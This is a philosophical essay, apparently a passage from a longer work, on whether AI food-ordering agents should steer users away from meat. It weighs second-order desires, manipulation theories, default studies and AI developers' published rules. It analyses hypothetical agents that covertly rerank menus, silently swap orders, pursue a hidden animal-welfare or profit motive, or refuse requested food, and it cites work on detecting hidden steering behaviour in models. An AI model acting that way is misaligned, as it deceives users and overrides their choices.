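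Like Dana, Owen has a second-order desire about his diet, and he is about to act against it. The table shows what agents with different purposes would do, assuming that each may mention a relevant fact before ordering but won't change the order.

| The agent's purpose | Dana orders chicken, over her limit | Owen orders lentils, short of his target |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the request | Orders it | Orders it |
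| Serve the reflective wish | Mentions her limit | Mentions his target |
| Protect animals, openly | Mentions the harm to chickens | Orders it |
| Protect animals, citing the user's wish | Mentions her limit | Orders it |

If an agent reminds Dana but not Owen, its makers cannot honestly claim that its purpose is to help people want what they wish to want. They may still be right to treat the two differently. Someone who openly steers people for the animals' sake has no reason to help Owen overcome his disgust, so the unequal treatment counts against the makers' stated justification but not against the moral case for steering.

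A company could also fail the test for innocent reasons. Owen's wish is probably much rarer than Dana's, and the company may never have thought of building a "more meat" mode. Its engineers may also have trained the model on health advice that favours vegetables. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could ask the company to add Owen's target and see whether it refuses on principle or only because few customers want that option.

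Passing the test is not conclusive either, because people like Owen are rare and a designer could help all of them with little effect on the larger aim of reducing meat sales. A more revealing comparison would use vague remarks. One user mentions feeling bad after a burger, and another mentions missing bacon since he gave it up. If the software offers the first user help with eating less meat but never offers the second help with eating more, it acts on less evidence when the wish is one its designer prefers. The tester would have to repeat each conversation many times, since answers to the same prompt vary.

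Testers can also draw pairs from real cases. CNA reports on Julie Bernstein, a 76-year-old vegan whose doctor advised her to eat chicken and steak for protein. She didn't want to, and ChatGPT gave her menus with lentils, quinoa and chia seeds instead. The counterpart would be a meat-eater whose doctor suggests a vegan diet and who asks for another way to reach the same medical goal. An even-handed assistant would help him keep meat in his meals as far as his condition allowed.

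### Giving the real reason

Users who discovered that an assistant had a hidden motive would have good reason to distrust it on other subjects. *"Moral Philosopher" Decries AI "Speciesism"* (Science and Culture Today, 2026), a hostile reply to Singer's essay, argues that building his views into AI would make its answers untrustworthy. It suggests that he develop his own system, and predicts that the result would be a "propaganda machine". OpenAI's published rules also warn against steering users in pursuit of an agenda. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) treats dietary steering as a suitable test case for detecting hidden behaviour, using examples of it alongside false attributions of authorship.

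Advocates reply that users can still choose chicken under their default, and that the assistant gives a reason for suggesting something else. This answers the complaint about trust only if the stated reason is the company's actual reason. "Good for the planet" may be true of a chickpea stir-fry, but a user who accepts that reason still hasn't been told why the assistant chose the dish. An honest version of the sample reply would mention that the company puts plant-based recipes first because of how farmed animals live, and then offer chicken or beef.

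Some users would find that preachy and go elsewhere. Anima International acknowledges that preventing cruelty is widely popular while veganism is not, and advises advocates to work where their priorities overlap with other people's. A recipe assistant might do this by leaving the chicken in a curry and suggesting a higher-welfare bird. The user would still get the dish she asked for, at a somewhat higher price, and the company would only have to defend the view that chickens raised for food should suffer less.

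## Which wish is the user's own, and who decides

A company that steers users away from meat for the sake of animals has to defend its own values. If it does so because users wish, on reflection, to eat less meat, it has to show that this wish is more truly theirs than their appetite for meat. Brown assumes it is, following Frankfurt, but several philosophers reject that premise.

Their objections matter most for a user whose wish is less settled than Dana's. Suppose Marta watches a documentary about slaughterhouses with her vegetarian flatmate. Before bed, she tells her shopping agent that she wishes she didn't like meat. She may have meant it, but she may also have felt guilty, wanted to please her flatmate, or still been thinking about the film. Three weeks later she asks the agent for a lamb curry.

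### Why the higher desire should win

On Frankfurt's theory, a person sides with one of two conflicting desires by wanting it to be the one that moves her. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replies that this second-order desire is still only a desire, and adding it to the conflict doesn't explain why it should have special standing. Someone might not care which of her second-order desires wins, and she would then be a wanton with respect to those desires. Marta craves lamb and wishes she didn't, but she may also wish to be an easy-going person who enjoys whatever is on the table. Her agent can't tell which of these desires is really hers by checking which are second-order.

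Frankfurt saw that the levels of desire could go on for ever. He answered that a person can end the series by identifying "decisively" with a desire, after which no question about higher levels remains. Watson calls this arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to go any higher. If her commitment is what matters, he argues, the levels are unnecessary, because she can commit herself directly to a course of action.

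Watson distinguishes what people want from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in it. A person's values are the aims and principles she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as part of a good life. Watson also thinks people usually first ask what to do, and only later, if at all, which of their desires they should act on.

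Watson's account describes Dana better than Frankfurt's theory does. She decided how often to eat meat and may never have asked herself what she would like to crave. The man whose doctor told him to give up bacon also has a value in Watson's sense, even if he likes having an appetite for it. If Watson is right, Dana's limit still has authority, but for a different reason: it expresses her judgement about how to eat.

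Marta's wish may not pass the same test. Watson points out that upbringing can leave people with attitudes they don't agree with, but which sound like values and make them feel guilty. Someone may feel bad about moving away from her family without thinking that she ought to stay. If Marta sees nothing wrong with eating lamb when she considers it calmly, her guilt doesn't show that she values giving it up. But the origin of a wish can't settle whether it is the person's own, since people get most of their values from parents, friends, books and films, and the documentary may have taught Marta something true. The table suggests what would help to tell whether the wish is hers.

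| Possible source of the wish | Probably her own if | Probably not her own if |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | She can say what is wrong with eating lamb, even when she doesn't feel guilty | She sees nothing wrong with it but feels bad anyway |
| Her flatmate | She keeps to it when she eats alone | She mentions it only when her flatmate is there |
| The documentary | She still agrees with it weeks later | She has lost interest by the next morning |

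Watson also describes desires that affect a person's judgement only while they last. Hunger might make Marta think that eating lamb is fine, and she might change her mind after dinner. A distressing film can turn her against eating meat just as temporarily, so her agent shouldn't assume that she thinks clearly when she is upset and badly when she is hungry.

Appetite does not always oppose a person's values. Watson notes that people value some activities only because they have the appetites for them, and that most would be sorry to lose their hunger and live on tasteless capsules. Marta may count enjoying lamb with her family among the good things in her life. Ordering the curry would then express a value too, and if her agent steered her away from it, the agent would be choosing between two of her values.

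### When her considered judgement is the worse guide

Watson still trusts what a person concludes on reflection. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that reflection can be a worse guide than feelings. Her example, discussed in *acting rationally* (2019), is Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry who believes she should finish her degree but feels dissatisfied and unmotivated. Her feelings may be responding to good reasons to leave that she missed when deliberating. If she quits on an impulse, she acts against her best judgement but may still be acting more rationally than if she had stayed.

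Whether this is possible depends on what rationality is. *Rational Requirements Rational Akrasia* (2017) distinguishes two conceptions. On one, being rational mainly means avoiding incoherent attitudes, so it is always irrational to judge that one ought to do something and not intend to do it. On the other, it means responding to one's reasons, and conscious deliberation is only one way to do that.

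*Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post about Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, gives the more ordinary example of an uncle who has some crazy notions but follows common sense in everyday life. He would be less rational if he lived by his notions. Suppose a video convinces Marta that people should eat nothing but fruit. She resolves to do so but keeps eating eggs, bread and lamb. An agent that acted on her resolution would do her more harm than one that ordered the food she asked for.

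Arpaly's argument can also support a reluctance to eat meat. A man might believe that animals don't matter yet be unable to bring himself to eat lamb, and his reluctance may be wiser than his belief. Huckleberry Finn likewise thinks it his duty to hand over Jim, a man escaping from slavery, but can't do it. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call such cases inverse akrasia. They explain why Huck deserves praise by replacing the "real self" of reflection with a "whole self". An action reflects more of the person when the beliefs and desires behind it are deep and don't conflict with others that are equally deep. By this measure, a love of lamb that goes back to childhood may be more Marta's own than a wish she formed after one film, though the wish may be more her own if she has worried about animals since she was six.

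Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel doesn't support what Arpaly takes from it. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* raises a problem for theories that locate the real self outside reflection, using the opposite case, in which someone does wrong by following her best judgement. We would normally blame her, which suggests that her considered judgement is part of her real self too.

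Arpaly denies that she is advising anyone to act against their best judgement. *Rational Akrasia* explains this using her distinction between an account of rationality and an instruction manual. "Ignore your best judgement when it is mistaken" may describe what a rational person would do, but nobody can follow it, because someone who thinks her judgement is mistaken has already changed it. An outsider can follow a similar rule. Marta's sister, for example, may see that the fruit diet is foolish and put eggs in front of her. Software could do this too, but its makers would be relying on their own view of what is good for Marta, and they know her less well than her sister does.

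### Acting in the name of a better self

Isaiah Berlin warned about such substitutions in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". Some philosophers divide a person into a higher self, which is rational and takes a long view, and a lower self, which follows its impulses. They then define freedom as rule by the higher self. Berlin feared that governments claiming to know what people's higher selves want could ignore what people actually ask for and coerce them in the name of their own freedom.

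Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified. But he rejected the claim that they aren't being coerced if their "real" selves wanted it all along. If Marta's agent refuses to order the lamb, its makers might try to show that the refusal is good for her. They can't say that the agent was only carrying out her wishes, because she also wanted the lamb and said so more recently.

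Dana's limit is less worrying, since she stated it and can withdraw it. Berlin's warning applies most clearly to software that infers a "real" wish from someone's browsing, and to some economists' search for an inner rational agent behind people's choices. Marta's case is in between because she did say something, but the agent would have to turn one bedtime remark into a policy for all her meals.

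The economist Thomas Schelling describes self-control as a contest between selves that take turns in charge. In a 1984 paper he discusses women who ask their obstetrician to withhold anaesthesia during childbirth. Some don't want gas within reach, because they know they would use it. If a woman begs for the gas during labour, her doctor has to decide which request to honour.

The self that makes plans considers more of the person's life, which is a reason to side with it, but it plans without feeling the pain or the hunger. Other tests for choosing between the selves can give conflicting answers. Marta was upset when she stated her wish, so siding with the calmer self might favour the lamb. Siding with the self that is in charge for longer would also favour the lamb if she has happily eaten meat on twenty of the past twenty-one days. But if she regretted most of those meals the next morning,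 siding with the self that lives with the results would favour the wish.

*multiplicity self narrative and akrasia* (2014) argues that a person can make two best judgements at once, one of which takes more into account than the other. She acts akratically if she follows the one that takes less into account, although doing so can still be rational. At a family dinner, Marta might judge that she has most reason to share the lamb and, considering her life as a whole, that she has most reason to refuse it. Her agent would then be wrong to treat her order as a mere impulse. It would also be wrong to assume that her reflective wish takes more into account, since on the night of the film she may have thought about lambs but not about her family.

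### How much weight a higher-order desire should get

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong sketches a system that starts from the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and then corrects them for bias. It treats something as a bias only if the person herself regards it as one at some level. Dana's craving would qualify because she disowns it, while the same craving in a contented meat-eater would not. This partly answers McCord's complaint that an AI system has to decide for itself what counts as a bias.

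Armstrong would also like to weigh ordinary preferences against preferences about preferences. A wish to stop procrastinating is good, but perhaps not if it stifles the imagination. He admits that it isn't clear how the weighing would work, so he assumes that higher-order preferences always win. The choice of weight alone can decide what the agent should do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dana's appetite counts three points for chicken and her reflective wish counts two for lentils. The agent should order chicken if the two have equal weight, but lentils if the wish counts double, because lentils then win by four to three. The agent can't tell from her orders or her limit which weight is right.

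Always letting the higher-order preference win avoids having to decide how much weight each order gets, but it can defeat the wish to eat less meat. Armstrong mentions a third-order preference for imagination that overrules part of the second-order preference against procrastination. Similarly, Dana may have spent years scolding herself about food and want to be less severe. She would then want chicken, want not to want it, and want the second wish to trouble her less. An agent that always served the highest-order wish would stop mentioning her limit. But perhaps she chose two meat meals a week instead of none to be gentle with herself, in which case a friendly reminder is compatible with everything she wants. The agent therefore needs to know why she set the limit as well as what it is.

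Armstrong also gives a case where the preference about preferences should give way. Many people want their choice between two things not to depend on a third. But a polite guest who doesn't want to look greedy takes the second-largest slice of cake, so her choice depends on a slice she leaves on the plate. Most people who noticed this would keep their manners and make an exception to the principle. Dana might also make an exception to her limit the first time it stopped her from eating her grandmother's roast.

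### Guessing who has the wish

These difficulties arise even when a user has stated her wish. Many users never do, so an app designed to help them has to infer it. Suppose 310 of an app's 1,000 users wish to eat less meat, in line with the 31% of people in the European Union who are willing to do so. Suppose also that 70% of these users browse vegetarian recipes, and that 20% of the others do too, perhaps because a vegetarian friend is coming to dinner. The last two percentages are invented.

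| | Browse vegetarian recipes | Don't browse them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the wish | 217 | 93 | 310 |
| Don't hold it | 138 | 552 | 690 |
| Total | 355 | 645 | 1,000 |

If the app flags everyone who browses such recipes, it flags 355 people, of whom 138 don't hold the wish. Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one line:

P(no wish | browsing) = (0.20 × 0.69) / (0.20 × 0.69 + 0.70 × 0.31) = 0.138 / 0.355 ≈ 39%

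The app would be wrong about 39% of the people it flagged, although the signal is more than three times as common among people who hold the wish as among those who don't. It would also miss 93 people who hold it. The error rate is sensitive to the assumed share of users who hold the wish, and willingness to eat less meat is a generous measure of a reflective wish. If only a fifth of users held it, the app would be wrong about 53% of the people it flagged.

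A second signal would help. If buying tofu were as informative as browsing recipes and independent of it, only about 15% of the users who did both would lack the wish. But an app that required both signals would miss just over half of the users who have the wish. The signals are also unlikely to be independent, since someone expecting a vegetarian guest might look up a recipe and buy the tofu for it.

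Whether 39% is too many depends on what the app does next. If it reorders the menu for all the flagged users, it does more good than harm only if the average harm to a user without the wish is less than about 1.6 times the average benefit to a user with it (217 divided by 138). Even then, it harms some users to benefit others, and none of them agreed to this. If the app instead asks flagged users whether they want to eat less meat, those it flagged wrongly lose a few seconds and may be irritated.

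Language models make asking easier. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by such models, note that the models can question users and store the answers. But a question can influence the answer. "Do you ever feel bad about eating animals?" will probably uncover more reflective wishes than "Are you happy with what you eat?", and may create some. Armstrong raises the same worry, and suggests that an AI system could learn preferences only from data it can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. This remedy is weak for diet, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone who ate meat had lapsed or was content to eat it, and past orders may reflect what was on the menu at the time.

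### Doyle's objection and Brown's reply

Casey Doyle argues in *Listening to algorithms* (2024) that there is something wrong with handing an inquiry into one's own mind to AI, and better data would not remove his objection. He compares it with the use of predictive algorithms in criminal law. A defendant may object if a court treats him as dangerous because people like him often reoffend, since he feels entitled to count as an exception. Doyle thinks people are entitled to the same treatment when the question is what they believe or want.

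His reason comes from agentialism, a theory of why people have special authority over what they think. According to this theory, a person makes up her mind as well as observing it, whereas a doctor could only observe it. As Brown reports the argument, anyone who infers what a person thinks from statistics about a group ignores her right to decide for herself what she thinks, wants and intends to do. In Doyle's example, a man announces that he is angry because his health band, which analyses his tone of voice, has told him so. An app that told Marta "You want to eat less meat", because 61% of people who browse the same recipes do, would be making a similar mistake, since she might not have decided even if the statistic were correct.

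Brown replies that people can use such predictions without deferring to them. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify began recommending series and playlists on that theme. The recommendations prompted her to consider her sexuality, but she reached the conclusion herself. Doyle restricts his argument to "pure deference", so it doesn't apply to her. Brown adds that it can be rational to learn from people like oneself. For example, someone deciding whether to have a child might ask how similar people have found parenthood.

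Brown's reply works for an app that shows Marta a pattern in her browsing and asks what she makes of it, but it doesn't cover an app that quietly moves the lamb down the menu because of that pattern. Marta can't weigh a prediction she doesn't know about, so the app's makers have deferred to it on her behalf. In the wider debate, Ning Fan argued in a 2025 article that AI is not an authority on our own minds, and Doyle has replied.

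### People who decide for others

Data can't settle every case, so somebody has to decide what the software does in the rest. A developer or retailer might promise to set its own tastes aside and follow the user's wish whenever it knows that wish. Experiments in *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) suggest that such a promise is hard to keep.

In one experiment, participants called Choosers could take €15 for certain or a lottery worth €16 on average. Other participants, called Choice Architects, knew the odds of the lottery and could let a Chooser decide or impose one of the options. Architects intervened over 60% less often when Choosers also had full information. When Architects could inform a Chooser, about 80% of Architects did so.

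In one version, Grossmann told the Architects what the Chooser would have picked with full information. An Architect who cared only about the Chooser could simply have given him that option. Many did take it into account, but their own preference mattered to a similar degree. Grossmann represents the value that an Architect places on an option as

W = φU + (1 − φ)V

where U is 1 if the Architect prefers the option and 0 if she doesn't, V is the same for the Chooser, and φ is the weight she gives to her own preference. A neutral Architect would have a φ of zero. Grossmann's estimate from the data was about a third, both when Architects had to guess the Chooser's preference and when they knew it.

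The Architects also chose the safe option more often than their own tastes explained. They imposed the €15 in 79.6% of cases where they and the Chooser both preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52.2% of cases where both preferred that. Grossmann found this in an exploratory analysis and suggests that Architects may have wanted to spare Choosers regret. An app designer may likewise see lentils as the safe option. She might put them first even when she and her users like chicken, because nobody is likely to blame her for it.

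These were small, one-off decisions about money, and the Architects had no customers to lose. A company has more reason to learn what its users want, but it also has more ways to project its own view onto them, because its designers choose the signals, weights and question wording as well as the final ranking.

### What AI developers tell their models

In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to raise a concern when a user's direction seems to conflict with her broader, long-term goals. They should not be preachy or paternalistic about minor matters, and they should respect her decision once she has understood the concern. A model that followed these instructions would mention Dana's limit and then order the chicken.

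In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally err on the side of the user's autonomy. Anthropic considers it acceptable for users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Dana would presumably endorse relying on it to count her meat meals, since she asked for that kind of help.

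Both companies would thus have their models speak up and then comply, but they differ in what may prompt the model to speak. OpenAI's rule refers to the user's goals, so it hardly applies to someone who is content with four meat meals a week. Anthropic's rule refers to the user's long-term flourishing, which can include things the user has never made a goal, such as a healthier heart, so it gives Claude more reason to raise the subject with that person. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and moralising, which is a reason not to raise it. To apply the test of what a user would endorse on reflection, a model also has to infer what that would be, and it may infer wrongly.

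A shopper may be using an agent that a supermarket or delivery company has built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model, with its own instructions added. Anthropic lets businesses restrict and customise what Claude does, but not make it work against users' basic interests. It is hard to say whether listing the most profitable curry first would break that rule.

### The retailer's interest in the answer

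A retailer can use either theory of what Dana really wants to justify the ranking that makes it more money. It can say that it serves her reflective wish if lentil curry is more profitable than chicken, or that it respects her choices if chicken is more profitable. Both statements may be true, but the reason for the ranking would be profit.

The platform algorithm in Schleef's experiment, for example, scores each option by subtracting its cost to the platform from its value to the user. Suppose, with invented figures on a scale from 0 to 1, that Dana would value the chicken at 0.8 and the lentils at 0.7, and that they cost the platform 0.6 and 0.3. The chicken scores 0.2 and the lentils 0.4, so the lentils come first. Dana might be grateful for the help with her limit. But if the price of lentils rose until they also cost the platform 0.6, they would score only 0.1, and the chicken would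 move to the top even though her wish hadn't changed.

Schleef cites research that found Amazon displayed its own brands more prominently than other products, and that in 72% of searches shoppers didn't go past the first page. Jones and Bergen raise a similar concern about conversational assistants. If advertising funds them, as it funds search engines, companies may be able to buy influence over what the assistants recommend. A user who takes her assistant for an adviser may be less wary of it than of a shelf display.

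The state could restrict such practices. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans large platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. Schleef notes that the ban may be hard to enforce and even to obey, because a platform that wants to build a fair ranking has to learn from purchases that its old ranking influenced. The ban also does not specify which of a customer's wishes a fair ranking should follow. If a government decided that too, Berlin's objection would apply, and the government might consider farmers, health budgets or climate targets as well as the customer.

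Users could also choose among rankings, and Schleef's experiment tested whether people can do this well. The 284 Americans in the analysis repeatedly picked one lottery from a list of ten. One algorithm ordered the list by the participant's own tolerance for risk for ten rounds, and the platform algorithm ordered it for another ten. Participants knew which rounds used "Algorithm 1" and which used "Algorithm 2", but not what either one was for.

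The platform algorithm cost them an average of $0.70 in expected winnings per round. They noticed some difference, since they took the first item on the list 45% of the time with the algorithm that served them and 21% of the time with the platform algorithm. Schleef then gave them a dollar to keep or to spend on a better chance of getting one of the algorithms for the last ten rounds. On average they paid 14 cents towards the better one, but their gains from it, the time saved and the order of the algorithms together explained only about 3% of the variation in what they paid.

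The low average payment was reasonable, because the stakes were so small that a participant who cared only about money should have paid nothing. The weak link between payment and benefit is more worrying. It suggests that if an app offered Dana two unexplained rankings, she might not pick the one that was better for her, even after using both. A dinner ranking would be harder to judge than a list of lotteries, since dishes differ in taste, price and much else.

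Schleef didn't test whether people choose better when they know what each algorithm is for, but suggests this for later research. One advantage of a rule such as "no more than two meat meals a week" is that Dana can check whether her agent is keeping to it by counting her dinners, without working out how the ranking was made or what the retailer earns from it.

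## When steering becomes manipulation

Although Dana can count her meat meals, she can't check a ranking that influences her without her knowledge. Many people would call that kind of influence manipulation. Manipulation differs from paternalism, since an agent can be openly paternalistic, for example by refusing to order the chicken. Philosophers disagree even about what manipulation is, and Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, recommends keeping that question separate from two others: what is wrong with manipulation, and when it may be justified anyway.

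### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On this account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in the way she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her own decision. Persuasion and coercion are open, because a person who hears an argument or a threat usually knows what the other side is doing.

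Lying is one way to manipulate. In an example from Susser and colleagues, someone gets a partner to clean the house by pretending that the partner's mother is coming to visit. But a manipulator can also play on desires, emotions or mental shortcuts without lying. Digital platforms make this easier because they hold detailed records of each user's behaviour and can change what that user sees from one moment to the next. A delivery app's data might show that Dana gives in to cravings after late meetings. The app could use this to sell her chicken or to hold her to her limit.

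In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising clearly fits this definition, while a sign warning drivers about deer clearly does not. Manipulation need not be secret. A frightening picture on a cigarette packet is in plain view, but it may still be manipulative because it targets the smoker's quick, intuitive reactions. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering cases such as a friend recommending a film in a cheerful voice, but it also leaves the designer of a shopping agent without a clear line between manipulation and acceptable influence.

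In "Manipulative Actions", the philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do. He argues that beliefs, desires and emotions can meet certain ideals or fall short of them. For example, beliefs should be true, and anger should be a response to a real wrong. A person acts manipulatively when he tries to make someone else's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that he himself thinks right for her. Iago manipulates Othello by stirring up jealousy that he knows has no basis, but a friend who makes Othello angry about a real injustice is not manipulating him.

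Anne Barnhill builds on Noggle's account but adds that manipulation must make a person fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in a way that is typically not in her own interest. Sunstein objects that a salesman can manipulate a customer into buying a car she ends up enjoying. Similarly, an app that tricks Dana into eating lentils has manipulated her even if she likes them.

Susser and colleagues mention another view, that manipulation is pressure short of coercion, and give blackmail as the example. On that view, an agent that asked Dana five times whether she was sure about the chicken might be manipulative, even though it hid nothing.

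### The verdicts on Dana's order

The table applies the three main accounts to the seven ways Dana's agent could respond when she orders a chicken curry, on the assumption that the agent's makers sincerely want to help her keep her limit.

| Response | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Meant to make her fall short (Noggle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order it | No | No | No |
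| Order it and mention the limit | No | No, if the wording is fair | No |
| Ask first | No | No | No |
| List a vegetarian curry first | Plausibly yes | Mildly, if at all | No, if the makers think she has reason to notice it |
| Vegetarian curry unless she objects | No, if she is likely to see the message | Depends on why she doesn't object | Depends on what the makers expect her to do |
| Swap silently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
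| Refuse | No | No | No |

Refusal is the most forceful response, but it isn't manipulative on any of these accounts, because Dana knows exactly what the agent has done and why. The silent swap is manipulative on all three, though it is an unusual case because the agent ignores the choice of dish she has already made rather than influencing it. The swap gives her a false belief about what is in the box, which influences what she does next, such as paying for the meal and trusting the agent with next week's shopping.

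Even a reminder can be manipulative if its wording is slanted. Sunstein imagines officials warning people that their risk of death from heart disease will triple, when it would rise only from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. The warning is true, but it frightens people more than the numbers justify. An agent that told Dana a curry would "triple" some tiny risk would be doing the same. A reminder such as "You have already had two meat meals this week" gives her the relevant fact and lets her decide.

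The accounts differ on the reordered list. Susser and colleagues discuss almost the same case, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, and call it "plausibly manipulative" because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias. They don't object to nutrition labels, which help people make a more informed choice. They also accept that a manipulative nudge may be justified if it does enough good, so they could call Dana's list manipulative and still approve of it. A line above the menu saying "vegetarian dishes first, because of your limit" would remove most of the secrecy.

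Sunstein is more lenient. He argues that some default is unavoidable, so choosing one is not manipulation unless somebody hides or suppresses something. He adds that when opting out is easy, people reject defaults they strongly dislike. This only partly answers Hausman and Welch, because a person may keep a default without deciding to.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply to Susser and colleagues that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. In Dana's case, a researcher could give some users an unlabelled list and others a labelled one, then ask them to explain their orders. If both groups understood their choices equally well, the case against the unlabelled list would be weaker, though some would still object to the secrecy itself.

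### The pre-filled basket

Suppose the agent puts a vegetarian curry in Dana's basket and sends her a message: "You have had two meat meals this week, so I have chosen the vegetable curry. Tap here for chicken." The influence isn't hidden, so Susser and colleagues would have little reason to call it manipulative. They would have more reason to if the agent had learned that Dana ignores messages while driving home and sent this one then, because she would be unlikely to see it in time.

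For Sunstein, whether a default is manipulative depends on whether it works by suggestion or by inertia. If Dana reads the message, takes it as advice and decides that the vegetable curry is a good idea, the agent has engaged her judgement. If she means to change the order but never does, the agent has relied on her tendency to put things off. An agent that fills two customers' baskets in the same way could therefore be manipulating one and only advising the other.

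Noggle would ask what the makers expected. If they expected Dana to read the message and remember her limit, they were trying to bring her choice closer to her own standards. But if they knew that most users never open such messages, and relied on that, they meant her to keep believing that chicken was on its way. That would be manipulative even if the vegetable curry was better for her.

Because Noggle focuses on intention, his account is lenient toward sincere zealots. Suppose an agent's makers believe that everyone should find meat disgusting, and the agent shows Dana a photograph of a slaughterhouse whenever she looks at chicken. By their own standards, the makers are helping her feel the right emotion, so Noggle's account doesn't count the photographs as manipulation. Sunstein's probably would, because they target a gut reaction. But Sunstein acknowledges in a footnote that his account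 has trouble with such cases too. An immediate attraction to a particular food doesn't normally involve deliberation, so an attempt to change it with vivid pictures may be manipulative even though it doesn't displace any deliberation.

This matters for anyone whose reflective wish is to lose her taste for meat. Arguments may not change an appetite, but unpleasant associations might. Sunstein thinks a person can justify such methods by agreeing to them, as when an alcoholic tells his wife to use any technique that will help him stop drinking. Dana hasn't agreed to any such methods. She only specified a number of meals, which allows the agent to count them but not to try to change her feelings about chicken.

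### Whom a vegetarian default moves

Whether a default respects the people it influences also depends on who those people are. The best evidence suggests that a vegetarian default does not mainly help users who wish to eat less meat, although makers who justify the default by pointing to those users assume that it does.

*Veg on the menu?* (Hielkema, Onwezen and Reinders, 2022) reports two online experiments with 740 people in Denmark and 749 in the Netherlands. They compared people who were cutting down on meat (meat-reducers) with meat-eaters who weren't (non-reducers). A vegetarian default on the menu led non-reducers, but not meat-reducers, to choose vegetarian food significantly more often. An attractive food label had a marginal effect on non-reducers and none on meat-reducers. Prompting people to think of themselves as either consumers or citizens made no difference to what they chose.

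The default may still have affected meat-reducers, since a real effect can be too small for an experiment to detect. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't by itself show that the groups differ. The meat-reducers may also have been choosing vegetarian food already, leaving the default fewer choices to change. And participants made these choices in an online study, where nobody was hungry and about to eat what they picked. Still, the finding makes it harder to present a general vegetarian default as help for people like Dana.

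Hielkema and colleagues conclude that programmes to reduce meat-eating could benefit from focusing on non-reducers, especially when they use menu defaults. This makes sense if the aim is to sell less meat, but the same finding is a reason to use another method if the aim is to help people do what they already wish to do. A non-reducer who accepts a vegetarian default is most like Sunstein's example of Gretchen, who was happy with her high-calorie lunches until the cafeteria promoted salad. Sunstein finds this kind of case the hardest to justify.

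A calculation with partly invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose again, in line with the European figure, that 31% of an app's users wish to eat less meat. The app makes vegetarian dishes the default for everyone. This changes 5% of the meals ordered by users with the wish and 15% of the meals ordered by the rest. These two percentages are invented, since the abstract of *Veg on the menu?* gives the direction of the results without their size. Out of 10,000 meals, the default then has these effects:

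| | Meals ordered | Share changed | Meals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the wish | 3,100 | 5% | 155 |
| Users without it | 6,900 | 15% | 1,035 |
| Total | 10,000 | 11.9% | 1,190 |

Only 155 of the 1,190 changed meals (about 13%) belong to people who wish to eat less meat. The share that serves this wish may be even smaller, because the 155 may include meals the user never wanted to give up, such as the first of Dana's two meat meals in a week. If the default changed the same share of meals in both groups, 31% of the changed meals would belong to people with the wish. For half to belong to them, the default would have to change their meals about 2.2 times as often as everyone else's.

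The app could instead apply the default only to users who have said they want to eat less meat. It would then change 155 meals rather than 1,190. Someone who cares mainly about chickens would object to giving up the other 1,035, and the designer would have to say openly whether the default is meant to serve users' wishes or to protect chickens.

### What happened in a Dutch canteen

Ardesch and colleagues tested a vegetarian default in a canteen at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The canteen put only vegetarian food in its display case. Customers could still order meat, but they had to find it on screens above the counter and ask for it. The canteen also moved hot meat snacks to the back, behind the vegetarian ones. Meat and vegetarian food cost about the same.

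The researchers counted lunch sales for two weeks on three occasions: six weeks before the change, immediately after it, and ten weeks after it.

| Items sold in two weeks | Before | Just after | Ten weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 604 | 168 | 78 |
| Vegetarian | 641 | 1,325 | 1,283 |
| Meat as a share of the total | 49% | 11% | 6% |

Meat sales kept falling after customers had time to learn where the meat was, so the effect was not just due to people failing to find it at first. Total sales were higher than before on both later occasions.

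Ardesch and colleagues found no statistically significant change in resentment among regular canteen users, although many people expect customers to resent this sort of change. Their survey asked whether the food on display, or the canteen's management, made people angry or threatened their freedom of choice. The average score for the threat from management rose from 7.9 to 8.7 and then fell to 8.3, on a scale from 4 to 20.

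The study had no control group, such as a similar canteen that kept its old display, so something else that changed over the 16 weeks may have contributed to the fall in meat sales. The canteen also began to offer more vegetarian dishes and fewer meat ones, to avoid waste, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the display. The sales figures didn't identify buyers, so they would look the same if some meat-eaters had started to have lunch elsewhere and vegetarians had taken their place.

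The survey has a related problem, because the people who answered it were not necessarily the people who bought lunch. It had 227 usable responses, 191 of them from women, and the respondents' average age was under 21. Anyone annoyed enough to stop visiting the canteen would have been unlikely to answer. If the default had mainly helped people act on their intentions, they might have agreed less strongly that they eat fewer vegetarian meals than they should. Their answers hardly changed, but that may only be because the survey reached the wrong people or because the question was about eating in general.

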